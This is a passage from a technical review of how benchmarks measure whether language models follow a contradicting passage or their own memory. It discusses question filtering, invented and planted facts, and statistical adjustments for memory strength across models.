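Kortukov and colleagues warned that stronger models would need more specialised questions, and newer models do leave far fewer usable ones. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of conflicts between languages, counts questions that postdate a model's training data and that the model gets wrong. Of about 12,000 questions, 5,129 meet both conditions for GPT-4o and 968 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o's questions can date from late 2023 onwards, while GPT-5.5's all date from after its December 2025 cutoff, so the two sets differ in period as well as size.

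Requiring consistent answers removes many one-off guesses from these sets. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asks each question five times and keeps it only if at least three answers agree. Two other models then judge whether the majority answer contradicts the passage. Of TriviaQA's 7,785 questions, 6,654 passed the first step and 767 passed both. However, an answer that appears three times out of five still counts the same as one that appears every time.

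### Questions that every model knows

Giving every model the same questions removes differences between test sets. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) sampled 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a collection of advanced multiple-choice questions. A language model judged that 142 of them had a plausible wrong option. Five models then answered those 142 several times without a passage. The researchers kept the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

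One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, whose symptoms point to blood collecting around the heart. The correct next step is to drain the blood, a procedure called pericardiocentesis. The false passage, written like an encyclopaedia article with references, recommends draining the space around the lungs instead.

Luo and colleagues applied the same 80% rule to samples from FaithEval and ConflictQA. The rule matters most for ConflictQA, because its memory answers came from GPT-4 and a newer model's may differ. The models then received each question with its false passage, chose an option and wrote a short justification. The prompt didn't say which source to trust.

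GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their memory answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over all five models, most replies followed the false passage on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. Models usually kept their memory answer when they pointed out the conflict in their justification, and GPT-5.4 did this most often.

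All five models had shown that they could answer these questions, so not knowing the answers doesn't explain why Gemini and the open-weight models followed the passages. In an unfiltered test, a model can seem faithful only because it doesn't know the answer. Filtering the questions avoids this problem, but the design has several drawbacks.

**The shared set can't be larger than the set of questions the weakest model can answer.** If five models each knew 90% of the answers, and their gaps in knowledge were unrelated, all five would know the same 59%. For ten models, the figure would be 35%. In practice, models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so fewer questions are lost, but those left are mostly about well-known facts. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, GPT-2 models recalled no book authors, so a set of questions that GPT-2 and other models could all answer would include none about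 authors. A comparison on the shared set would barely test obscure or recently changed facts, which are often the ones people look up.

**Adding a model can change every other model's score.** Luo and colleagues reapply the filter for each group of models. Suppose a model follows the passage on 50 of 86 questions, or 58%. A weaker model then joins the comparison and fails the 80% rule on 36 questions, so those are dropped for both models. If the first model followed the passage on 30 of them, its score falls to 20 out of 50, or 40%, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Two studies that start from the same questions can therefore report scores that aren't comparable.

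**Memory strength still varies above the threshold.** In the multiple-choice tests, a model passed a question if it answered correctly in at least four of its five attempts. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly each time would pass about a third of the time, and one with a 95% chance would nearly always pass. Questions that the weakest model can barely answer are also likely to be among those the strongest model knows best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 may therefore have kept more memory answers because their memories were firmer, even though all five models passed the same filter. More closed-book samples would show whether the models' memories differed in strength.

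The rule also keeps only true memories, so it can't show how readily a model gives up a false one.

Researchers can instead keep only questions that models don't know. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents combine information from long case files, three models attempted all 1,604 questions closed-book (without the files), and the researchers dropped the 190 that more than one model answered correctly. They point out that these models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions are too low by construction, because the filter selected questions that the models mostly failed. The filter accounts only for what those three models know, so a model that took no part in it may know more of the answers.

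### Separate scores for right and wrong memories

Researchers can keep the questions and sort them by whether each source leads to the right answer. In *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four small open models answer about 69,000 questions twice, once from memory and once with a passage. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on which of the model's two answers are correct. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions in each cell for two of the models.

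| Closed-book answer | Answer with the passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.0 | 20.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 32.7 | 19.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 10.3 | 23.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.0 | 36.7 |

Zhu and colleagues use the cells to test methods that choose between a model's two answers. They calculate three scores:

CF = accuracy on questions where only the answer with the passage is right

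KF = accuracy on questions where only the closed-book answer is right

MFS = (CF + KF) / 2

The macro faithfulness score (MFS) is the average of context faithfulness (CF) and knowledge faithfulness (KF). Averaging lowers the score of methods that always rely on the same source. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, always using the passage gives a CF of 100% but a KF of only 4.2%, for an MFS of 52.1%.

These scores work well for comparing methods on one model, but CF can't show which of several models follows context more faithfully. A model that simply answers with the passage always has a CF of 100%, because CF covers only questions that it answers correctly that way. If it ignores a true passage and repeats a false memory, its answers with and without the passage are both wrong, so the question falls into the last cell and doesn't affect CF.

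Even for more elaborate methods, the scores of different models cover different questions. SABER, the researchers' own method for choosing between the two answers, has a CF of 66.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, based on roughly 25 of the 240 test questions, and 85.2% with Qwen-2.5-3B, based on roughly 60. Llama-3.1-8B's score covers fewer questions because the model already knew more of the answers.

Researchers can avoid the automatic 100% by sorting questions by whether the passage is right, as ClashEval does for its two bias measures. Ignoring a passage then counts against the model. But each group still mixes memories of very different strengths, because a wrong answer from memory may be a guess that the model would change on the next attempt or a false belief that it repeats every time.

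Suppose models A and B each give wrong closed-book answers to 100 questions and then see true passages. Both follow the passage 95% of the time when their answer was a guess and 60% of the time when it was a firm belief.

| | Guesses | Firm beliefs | Follows the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 67% |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 88% |

The models respond to evidence in the same way, but B scores 21 points higher. Real models could differ like this, since Tan and colleagues' results imply that larger models' errors are more often self-consistent. If firm false beliefs are harder to change with evidence than guesses are, looking only at wrong answers will make larger models seem less responsive to evidence.

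Correct answers have the same problem. A model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test or recall a fact it only half remembers, and either counts the same as an answer it always gets right. A model with many guessed or half-remembered answers will give them up more easily when a passage contradicts them, so it will seem more faithful to the context than a model that knows the same answers well.

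## Do invented or planted facts remove the difference?

Models have learned real facts to different degrees, so sorting or filtering real questions always leaves some difference in memory strength. Invented facts avoid this problem because no model has learned anything about people and places that don't exist, so memory strength should be near zero for all models. Researchers can also plant facts by training a model on made-up statements, repeating some more often than others to control how firmly the model remembers each one.

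### Real documents with the names changed

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) started with 100 documents about well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each document, replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. This gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

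The replacements had to follow rules that kept each document consistent. If an attack left fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order, and new values had to be close enough to the old ones to avoid impossible results, such as a person living to 800. A language model drafted the names, questions and rules, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the names didn't exist. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours in total reviewing the drafts and had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

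Some questions ask for a fact stated in the document, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or some other inference. For example, one fictitious document says that Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and that the Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed in 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. Each type of question has three versions, in which the answer changes with the replacements, stays the same or is missing from the document.

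Questions about the same document aren't independent, because a confusing document can cause several errors. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers therefore repeatedly drew whole documents at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change in accuracy each time.

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. For fictitious reasoning questions, the last column gives the share of errors in which the model gave the answer from the real document.

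| Model | Real | Fictitious | Drop | Errors that match the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 3.19 |
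| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 2.53 |

The study's headline figure, an accuracy drop of up to 15.7 percentage points, comes from only one model (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) and one type of question (100 inference questions whose answers changed). Its confidence interval is 6.5 to 24.8 points. Across all reasoning questions whose answers changed, the nine models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and every drop was statistically significant. Accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points when the models only had to find a changed fact in the document, and the drop was statistically significant for six models.

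Removing the help from memory hardly changed the ranking. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think swapped places.

Very few of the models' errors matched the real answers, though many should have if the models had been reciting remembered answers instead of reading. However, a question about Velanthor contains little that would lead a model to recall the real country, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The share of errors that matched the real answer was still only 2.0% to 3.2%. Familiar content seems to help in some other way, which the study doesn't identify. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the drop wasn't clearly larger for documents whose names were more common in the training data.

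### Why the questions have to match

Models also scored lower on altered passages in an earlier benchmark, *CofCA*. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages, wrote 900 questions about them, and compared models' scores with those on 900 questions from three existing datasets of real facts. Tighidet and colleagues object that the two sets share neither passages nor questions. The altered set may be harder, which could explain the whole gap. The altered questions also have no real answer to compare a wrong answer with, so the design can't show whether a model answered from memory.

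CofCA also mixes real and invented names. In one example, the coach of the Chinese national basketball team is named Alice Brown. A model may have learned the real coach's name in training, and the passage would then contradict what it learned.

MemoReason's partial-replacement condition tests such mixtures by replacing between 10% and 90% of the names and numbers. The documents then contain false statements about real people and places, which can conflict with what a model learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% on the real documents to 91.88% with 80% of the items replaced, then rose to 92.30% when everything was fictitious. Five of the other six models tested also recovered, by less than one percentage point. These recoveries are consistent with conflict with memory causing some errors in the mixed documents, but they are too small to establish it.

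### Do invented names make reading harder?

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) found a different result with a similar design. It uses two matching collections of over 6,000 documents, one about real people and places and the other with invented names. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each question requires facts from two to four documents.

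Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on those with invented names, which confirms that memory did not help with the invented names. When the prompt contained ten documents, including all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real facts can distract a model from the text.

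The results may differ partly because MemoReason's real documents are mostly Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen in training. In SynthWorlds, a language model wrote both collections, so neither was familiar. Part of MemoReason's drop may therefore come from losing familiar wording.

When the models had to search for the documents, the search component found fewer of the right ones in the collection with invented names. GPT-5-mini's advantage on the real questions was 4.0 points larger with a single search than with no documents. A comparison of how well models read should therefore give every model the same passages.

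Researchers can also generate new facts. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes a test that creates new biographies each time and lets researchers control where the relevant facts appear and how many similar facts surround them. Because the biographies are new each time, models can't learn the answers from a published test.

### What invented facts leave out

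A test with invented facts puts every model's questions in the weakest strength group. The imaginary models L and S would score 98% and 90%, which correctly puts L ahead at that level. But L would score 98% whether it followed the context on 70% of its strong-memory questions or on 20%. The test measures how well a model reads without help from memory, not how willing it is to override a firm belief, which is what a conflict test is meant to measure.

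Testing only unknown subjects can hide differences between models that appear on familiar ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested whether five recent models would follow a single false sentence about subjects from PopQA, which were divided into three groups by page views. On the least-viewed subjects, all five followed the sentence about 95% to 100% of the time. On the most-viewed, four still did so at least 94% of the time, but Llama 4 Maverick did so only 72% of the time. The difference was larger when the model gave its own answer before seeing the sentence. Llama then followed the sentence 84.6% of the time on the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% on the most-viewed.

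### Planting facts of known strength

Researchers can only study resistance to evidence in models that have already learned something the evidence contradicts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 made-up people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and field of study. They worded the training texts, test passages and questions differently, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They then measured how well the models recalled facts without a passage, how well they answered from passages about people who weren't in the training data, and which answer they gave when a passage contradicted what they had learned.

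When each training document stated a fact only once, the model learned the facts but couldn't answer from a passage. When documents repeated each fact in different words, it also learned to answer from a passage. However, it then consistently followed passages that contradicted the facts it had learned, even though it gave the learned answers an average probability of 99.8% when no passage was provided.

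The researchers then made 1% of the facts false at their first mention in a document and left the later mention correct. As training continued, the model began to answer from memory rather than from the text, probably because earlier text was no longer a fully reliable guide to what came later. But it also became worse at using text about new people, with accuracy falling to 31.5%. Making some people appear much more often than others raised that accuracy to 84.0%, probably because the model still needed the text for the rare ones.

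This last version also varied memory strength. The researchers controlled how often the model saw each person, so a difference between common and rare people can be attributed to that frequency. For the most common 5% of people, the model came to prefer answers from memory. For the rarest 5%, it kept following the passage, sometimes even when it could recall the correct answer without the passage.

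Memory strength predicted resistance only when the training data contained some false statements. With 1% false first mentions, a 10-point rise in the closed-book probability of an answer went with a 3.3-point rise in the share of memory answers, which is within the range found in ClashEval. Without them, the rise was 0.2 points. Models with equally strong memories can therefore differ greatly in how often they follow contradicting text, which is the difference a fair comparison is meant to reveal.

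Post-training can also change this tendency, as it did in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues. Kim and colleagues trained two models to follow instructions and tested them on false statements about capital cities. After this training, the share of answers that came from memory fell from 86.8% to 18.3% for Pythia-6.9B and from 55.1% to 21.4% for OLMo-7B.

The experiment also shows that a model can still favor particular answers when a name is invented. When asked about people it had never seen, the model gave the correct next token a probability of only 2% to 3%, but its predictions were about as concentrated as an even choice among three tokens.

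### Limits of planted facts

In principle, researchers could plant the same facts in every model they want to compare, at several levels of strength, and then contradict them. Giving each model the same number of repetitions wouldn't ensure that they know the facts equally well, because some models learn faster than others. The variety of the training text also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training on one repeated sentence, accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring. With restatements, questions and implications of the same fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Researchers would therefore have to measure closed-book recall after planting the facts and continue training until recall matched across models.

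The controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues used models with eight layers, far smaller than the models people use. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) justifies using small models by citing earlier findings that small models trained on made-up biographies store and use facts much as large models do. Kim and colleagues also found that Pythia and OLMo, like the small models, shifted from answering from the context to answering from memory during their original training, but they tested this only on capitals.

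It is also uncertain whether planted facts behave like those learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by training it on 40,000 documents consistent with the fact and 40,000 ordinary web texts. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The model generally kept plausible false beliefs when told that its training had included something false, and during a four-turn debate with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much more fragile.

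The researchers also planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Facts about invented people may therefore be the safest to plant, since they don't contradict anything the model has already learned.

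Training can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 500 further training steps on 1,000 made-up people were enough to change how strongly a model preferred answers from memory. Slocum and colleagues added the web texts partly because, without them, the model brought up the planted fact in reply to unrelated questions. A comparison would need to test each model on unrelated conflict questions before and after planting, to check whether its general tendency to follow context had changed.

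The amount of training required is another obstacle. Kim and colleagues' small models took four to six hours each to train on one graphics processor, but planting 100 facts using Slocum and colleagues' usual method would take 4 million supporting documents, and the training would have to be repeated for every model. Outside researchers can't plant facts in closed models this way unless the developer lets them train the models further.

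## Can scores be adjusted for memory strength after the test?

Researchers can also keep all the questions and correct for memory strength afterwards. They can group the questions by memory strength and average each model's results across the groups, using the same weights for every model, or they can include memory strength in a regression. They can also measure how much the passage shifted a model's preference between answers, instead of which answer it chose. These corrections need no new questions or extra training. But each assumes something about how memory and evidence combine, and they can rank the same models differently.

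### Common weights

An overall context-following rate weights each strength group by the model's own share of questions in it. Standardisation replaces those shares with common weights:

R*_m = Σ_g (v_g × r_mg)

Here r_mg is the share of questions in group g on which model m gives the context answer, and v_g is the group's weight. The weights are the same for every model and add up to 1. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

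In the example of models L and S, L follows the context more often in both groups but scores lower overall because most of its memories are strong. With equal weights, the scores are

L: 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84%

S: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%

The raw scores were 75.6% and 82.0%, so standardisation reverses the order. Other weights give other scores.

| Weights (weak / strong memory) | L | S | L's lead |
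|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 14.0 points |
| 20% / 80% (L's own shares) | 75.6% | 58.0% | 17.6 points |
| 80% / 20% (S's own shares) | 92.4% | 82.0% | 10.4 points |

L scores higher whatever the weights, because its rate is higher in each group, but the weights determine whether its lead is as small as 8 points or as large as 20. A standardised score therefore means little unless researchers state the weights.

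If one model has the higher rate on weak-memory questions and the other on strong-memory ones, the weights also decide the ranking. Suppose model C follows the context on 99% of weak-memory questions and 50% of strong-memory ones, while model D does so on 90% and 60%. With equal weights, D leads 75.0% to 74.5%. If the weak-memory group gets 70% of the weight, C leads 84.3% to 81.0%. Neither model is more faithful in general, so the rates for each group are more informative than any single score.

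Standardisation doesn't always change much. Averaging Li and colleagues' results for date questions with equal weight on each of the four memory-strength groups gives ChatGPT a memory-answer ratio of 8.3%, compared with 9.2% before adjustment. LLaMA2-7B's adjusted ratio is 1.2%.

The method needs enough questions from every model in every group. Suppose L and S each answer 500 questions. S has only 100 in the strong group, but they count for half of its standardised score, which raises the standard error from 1.7 points to 2.6. If S had only 10 questions in that group, the standard error would be about 8 points, and L's 14-point lead could be due to chance.

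A model with no questions in a group has no rate there, so it can't have a standardised score. This would happen if researchers compared GPT-2, which recalled no book authors in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, with a model that knows most of them. They could limit the comparison to groups where both models have questions, for example by weighting each group by the smaller of the two models' shares. Those weights would change whenever they added another model.

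### Regression on memory strength

A regression can use the strength estimates directly, without sorting them into groups:

logit P(context answer) = a_m + b_m × strength + question effect

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%. The intercept a_m is model m's log-odds of following the context on an average question when memory strength is 0. The slope b_m is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. It is negative if the model follows the context less often when its memory is stronger. The question effect covers anything that makes all models more or less likely to follow the context on a given question, such as how plausible the context's answer is.

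The meaning of a_m depends on where the strength scale has its zero point. In the paraphrase-consistency score S(Q), 0 means that all the answers agree, so comparing a_m means comparing models on their strongest memories. For L and S, the difference in a_m is 1.7 if 0 stands for weak memory and 0.8 if it stands for strong memory. For C and D, moving the zero point changes which model has the higher a_m.

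Researchers often centre the scale by subtracting the average strength from every estimate. They have to subtract the same value for all models. Subtracting each model's own average would compare L on a typical question for L with S on a typical question for S, which would bring back the difference in knowledge. S would then have the higher a_m, at 1.76 against 1.46.

A regression can produce an estimate even when the models have no levels of memory strength in common. If all of L's memories were strong and all of S's were weak, the regression would extend each model's line into a range where that model has no data. Researchers can check for this by counting each model's questions at each strength level before running the regression.

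When five models answer the same 450 questions, their 2,250 replies aren't independent. If a false sentence is absurd, for example, all five models may reject it. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating all replies to the same question as one cluster.

Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, shows how much clustering can matter using a Dutch trial of letters meant to discourage children from smoking. In one analysis, the effect was significant when pupils were treated as independent (p = 0.031), but not after allowing for similarities between pupils at the same school (p = 0.121). When two models answer the same questions, however, clustering can make the estimated difference between them more precise than it would be with separate questions, because a question that is hard for both lowers both rates and leaves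 the gap unchanged.

Researchers can also use generalised estimating equations (GEE), which allow for the correlation between replies without estimating an effect for each question. GEE slopes are closer to zero, so they aren't directly comparable with slopes from a regression that includes question effects. In one of Van Breukelen's invented datasets, about people measured twice, the same slope was −0.81 with a separate effect for each person and −0.65 with GEE.

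The slope also depends on the test material. In *CUB*, a benchmark of techniques for controlling how models use context, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured memory strength as the probability of a model's top answer token without context, and correlated it with how often models gave the answer that a conflicting context supported. The rank correlation was −0.44 for single sentences contradicting well-known facts, 0.09 for edited Wikipedia passages and 0.26 for fact-checking evidence, where the right response was often that the evidence was insufficient. These correlations pool the models, so they mix differences between models with differences between questions. A regression with a separate a_m for each model separates the two.

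Even after a perfect adjustment for memory, a_m would still reflect other causes. Without any context, Cohere's Command A gave the correct answer for 90.6% of the single-sentence facts in CUB, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for 89.4%. With a conflicting sentence as context, Command A gave the context's answer 100% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 2.6%. The prompt apparently explains that gap, which is too large to come from the difference in memory. The original prompt had no instruction about the context, and when Hagström and colleagues chose a better prompt for each model, the rates were 92.8% for Command A and 100% for GPT-4.1 mini.

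### Five models before and after stating an answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026) applies this kind of regression to 450 PopQA questions and five models, using GEE and a separate regression for each model. It measures memory strength as the logarithm of the monthly page views of the question's subject.

In the simplest version of the test, the model received one false sentence followed by the question. In another version, the conversation already contained the question and the model's closed-book answer. In the next message, the model was told that a new source disagreed, then given the false sentence and the question again. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model followed the false sentence, for the 150 least-viewed and 150 most-viewed subjects. The slopes are for the version in which the model had already answered.

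| Model | Sentence only: least viewed | Sentence only: most viewed | After own answer: least viewed | After own answer: most viewed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | −0.391 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | −0.376 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | −0.503 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | −0.383 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | −0.445 |

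When the models were given only the sentence, the subject's popularity clearly affected only whether Llama followed it. Once the models had stated their own answer, all five had a significant negative slope, meaning they followed the sentence less often for more popular subjects. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit on the log scale) lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. With Claude's slope, a model that followed the sentence 95% of the time for a subject with 100 monthly views would do so about 89% of the time at 1,000 views and 76% at 10,000.

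Gemini has the steepest slope, although its rate fell by only 1.5 points between the least-viewed and the most-viewed subjects. A steep slope can produce such a small drop because a given change in log-odds changes a rate by few percentage points when the rate is near 100%. With a slope of −0.5, a one-unit increase in the predictor lowers a rate of 96% to about 94%, but a rate of 50% to about 38%. Gemini's slope is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to −0.10. In a related test that counted replies with neither answer as a separate category, popularity no longer had a significant effect on Gemini (p = 0.094).

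The size of the effect depends on how the test presents the model's earlier answer. When a single message included that answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, with no clear effect of popularity. When the answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, the rate was 84.0%. Only the second version included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the earlier turn may not explain the whole difference.

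The test format can also change the ranking. When the models saw only the false sentence, DeepSeek followed it more often than Llama at every level of popularity, but when they had already given their own answers, DeepSeek followed it less often at every level. No adjustment for memory strength would reconcile these results, because the models and their memories were the same in both tests.

The slopes show how popularity affects each model, but we can't use page views to adjust a comparison between models, since they are the same for all five. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly without context and DeepSeek answered 40%, so at the same number of page views, GPT-5.5 would usually have the firmer memory. The regressions also didn't include whether the model knew the answer, which mattered for Llama. In the single-message version, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the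 questions it had answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference.

A further regression added the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry. Page views still predicted resistance, but edits didn't (p = 0.893), whereas Marjanović and colleagues found that edits were the better predictor in DYNAMICQA. The difference in datasets may explain this, because PopQA is mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. The newer study also counted edits to the subject's whole entry, so many were unrelated to the fact being tested.

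### A noisy estimate removes only part of the difference

Standardisation and regression both adjust for estimated memory strength, but the model's answer depends on true memory strength. If the estimate contains random errors, some firm memories end up in the weak group and some guesses in the strong group. Models then still differ in true memory strength within each group, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of knowledge.

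Suppose again that models A and B both follow the passage 95% of the time when their memory is weak and 60% of the time when it is firm, and that A has firm memories for 80% of the questions and B for 20%. The table shows each model's score, with the weak and firm groups weighted equally, if the estimate of memory strength puts a given share of questions in the wrong group.

| Questions in the wrong group | A | B | B's lead |
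|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 67.0% | 88.0% | 21.0 points |
| 20% | 69.8% | 85.2% | 15.4 points |
| 10% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 74.7% | 80.3% | 5.6 points |
| 0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 points |

When one question in ten is in the wrong group, almost half of the false lead remains after adjustment, and when one in five is, almost three quarters remains. Errors of this size are likely with only seven paraphrases. In a conflict test, the remaining error puts the more knowledgeable model at a disadvantage. If that model still scores lower after adjustment, the reason may be a poor estimate of memory strength. If it scores higher, the result is more convincing, because random errors of this kind can't have created its lead.

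Random error in the strength scores makes the regression slope too shallow. If half of the variation in the scores were noise, a linear regression would find about half of the true slope, and a logistic regression would underestimate it by a similar amount. The regression then adjusts too little for the more knowledgeable model's stronger memories, and that model's a_m comes out too low.

Collecting more closed-book answers is the most direct remedy. Researchers could also estimate strength from two separate sets of paraphrases, use the agreement between the two estimates to calculate how noisy the scores are, and correct the slope. But they would still have to decide how to interpret a given score for each model. If 20% of questions were in the wrong group, 94% of the questions in A's apparent strong group would actually reflect firm memories, but only 50% of those in B's would. Van Breukelen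 warns that such a correction requires an assumption about the true difference between the groups at the start. Depending on that assumption, the correction can leave the regression result unchanged or give the same result as a comparison of changes.

### How far does the context move the model?

Change scores compare a model's probabilities with and without the context, so they can detect an effect even when the model keeps its answer. In one example from CUB, Qwen2.5-7B judged a false claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. When it was given a text that didn't settle the matter, its probability for "False" fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and its probability for "None", the answer the text supported, rose to 0.25. A score based on the final answer counts this shift as no use of the context.

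Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define two change scores. The persuasion score measures how much one context c changes the probabilities of all possible answers a to a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) × log[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 if the context doesn't change the probabilities. Strictly, p(a | q) is the average probability of the answer over all the contexts in the test, not its probability without any context.

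The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Susceptibility equals the mutual information between the context and the answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. A susceptibility of 0 means the context has no influence on the answer.

Du and colleagues tested whether models are less susceptible to context when they know the subject. For each of 122 types of fact, such as capitals or official languages, they took 50 real people, places or other subjects and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They paired these subjects with 600 one-sentence contexts. Pythia-6.9B was significantly less susceptible on the real subjects for 73 of the 122 types with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The effect generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest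 model, with 70 million parameters.

This fits the idea that memory makes a model harder to sway, but it also means that susceptibility depends on knowledge, so a model that knows little could get a high score for that reason alone. Only 6 of the 600 contexts mentioned any given subject, and the average gave all 600 the same weight. The score therefore largely reflects how much sentences about other subjects affect the answer. Du and colleagues used only next-token probabilities, which can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

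The persuasion score measures movement towards any answer, so a high score doesn't show that the model adopted the context's answer. Du and colleagues compared contexts that made Pythia-6.9B give the context's answer with contexts that didn't change its original answer. For open questions, the successful contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores in 59% of fact types, compared with only 34% for yes-or-no questions.

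Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, score a finished answer instead. They calculate its perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text unlikely, once without the context (P_E) and once with it (P_C). They leave out words such as "and" and any words that appear in the question. The score is

r = log(P_E / P_C)

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1

The measure ranges from −1 to 1 and simplifies to (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C). For the answer that David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist, a context about his work on proteins scores 0.91, and one about an English footballer of the same name scores −0.94.

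In three experiments, ConSens separated answers or contexts that should score high from those that should score low with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. In one of them, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.83 on average when it was given a passage and −0.34 when it answered from memory. Vankov and colleagues calculated the perplexities with a separate small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the method also works for answers from closed models. But the score then measures how much more likely the context makes the answer for Llama, not how much the context influenced the model that wrote it. If a model recalls a fact that is also in the passage, its answer can score high even though it did not use the passage.

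*SCORE* (2026) measures how much each part of a context contributes by removing one claim at a time and recording the change in the model's confidence in its answer.

### The starting point affects the score

Suppose model X gives the context answer a probability of 0.001 without the passage and 0.5 with it. Model Y goes from 0.1 to 0.8. In log-odds, X moves from −6.9 to 0, a shift of 6.9, and Y moves from −2.2 to 1.4, a shift of 3.6. X's shift is almost twice as large, but X is still less likely than Y to give the context answer with the passage.

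The table compares several ways of scoring the same two models. Continuous context utilisation (CCU), the measure in CUB, divides a rise in probability by the largest possible rise. The persuasion scores assume only two possible answers and start from the closed-book probabilities. The ConSens row applies the formula to each model's own probabilities.

| Measure | X (0.001 to 0.5) | Y (0.1 to 0.8) | Higher score |
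|---|---|---|---|
| Final probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | Y |
| Rise in probability | 0.50 | 0.70 | Y |
| CCU | 0.50 | 0.78 | Y |
| Shift in log-odds | 6.9 | 3.6 | X |
| Persuasion score | 2.76 | 1.36 | X |
| ConSens formula | 0.996 | 0.78 | X |

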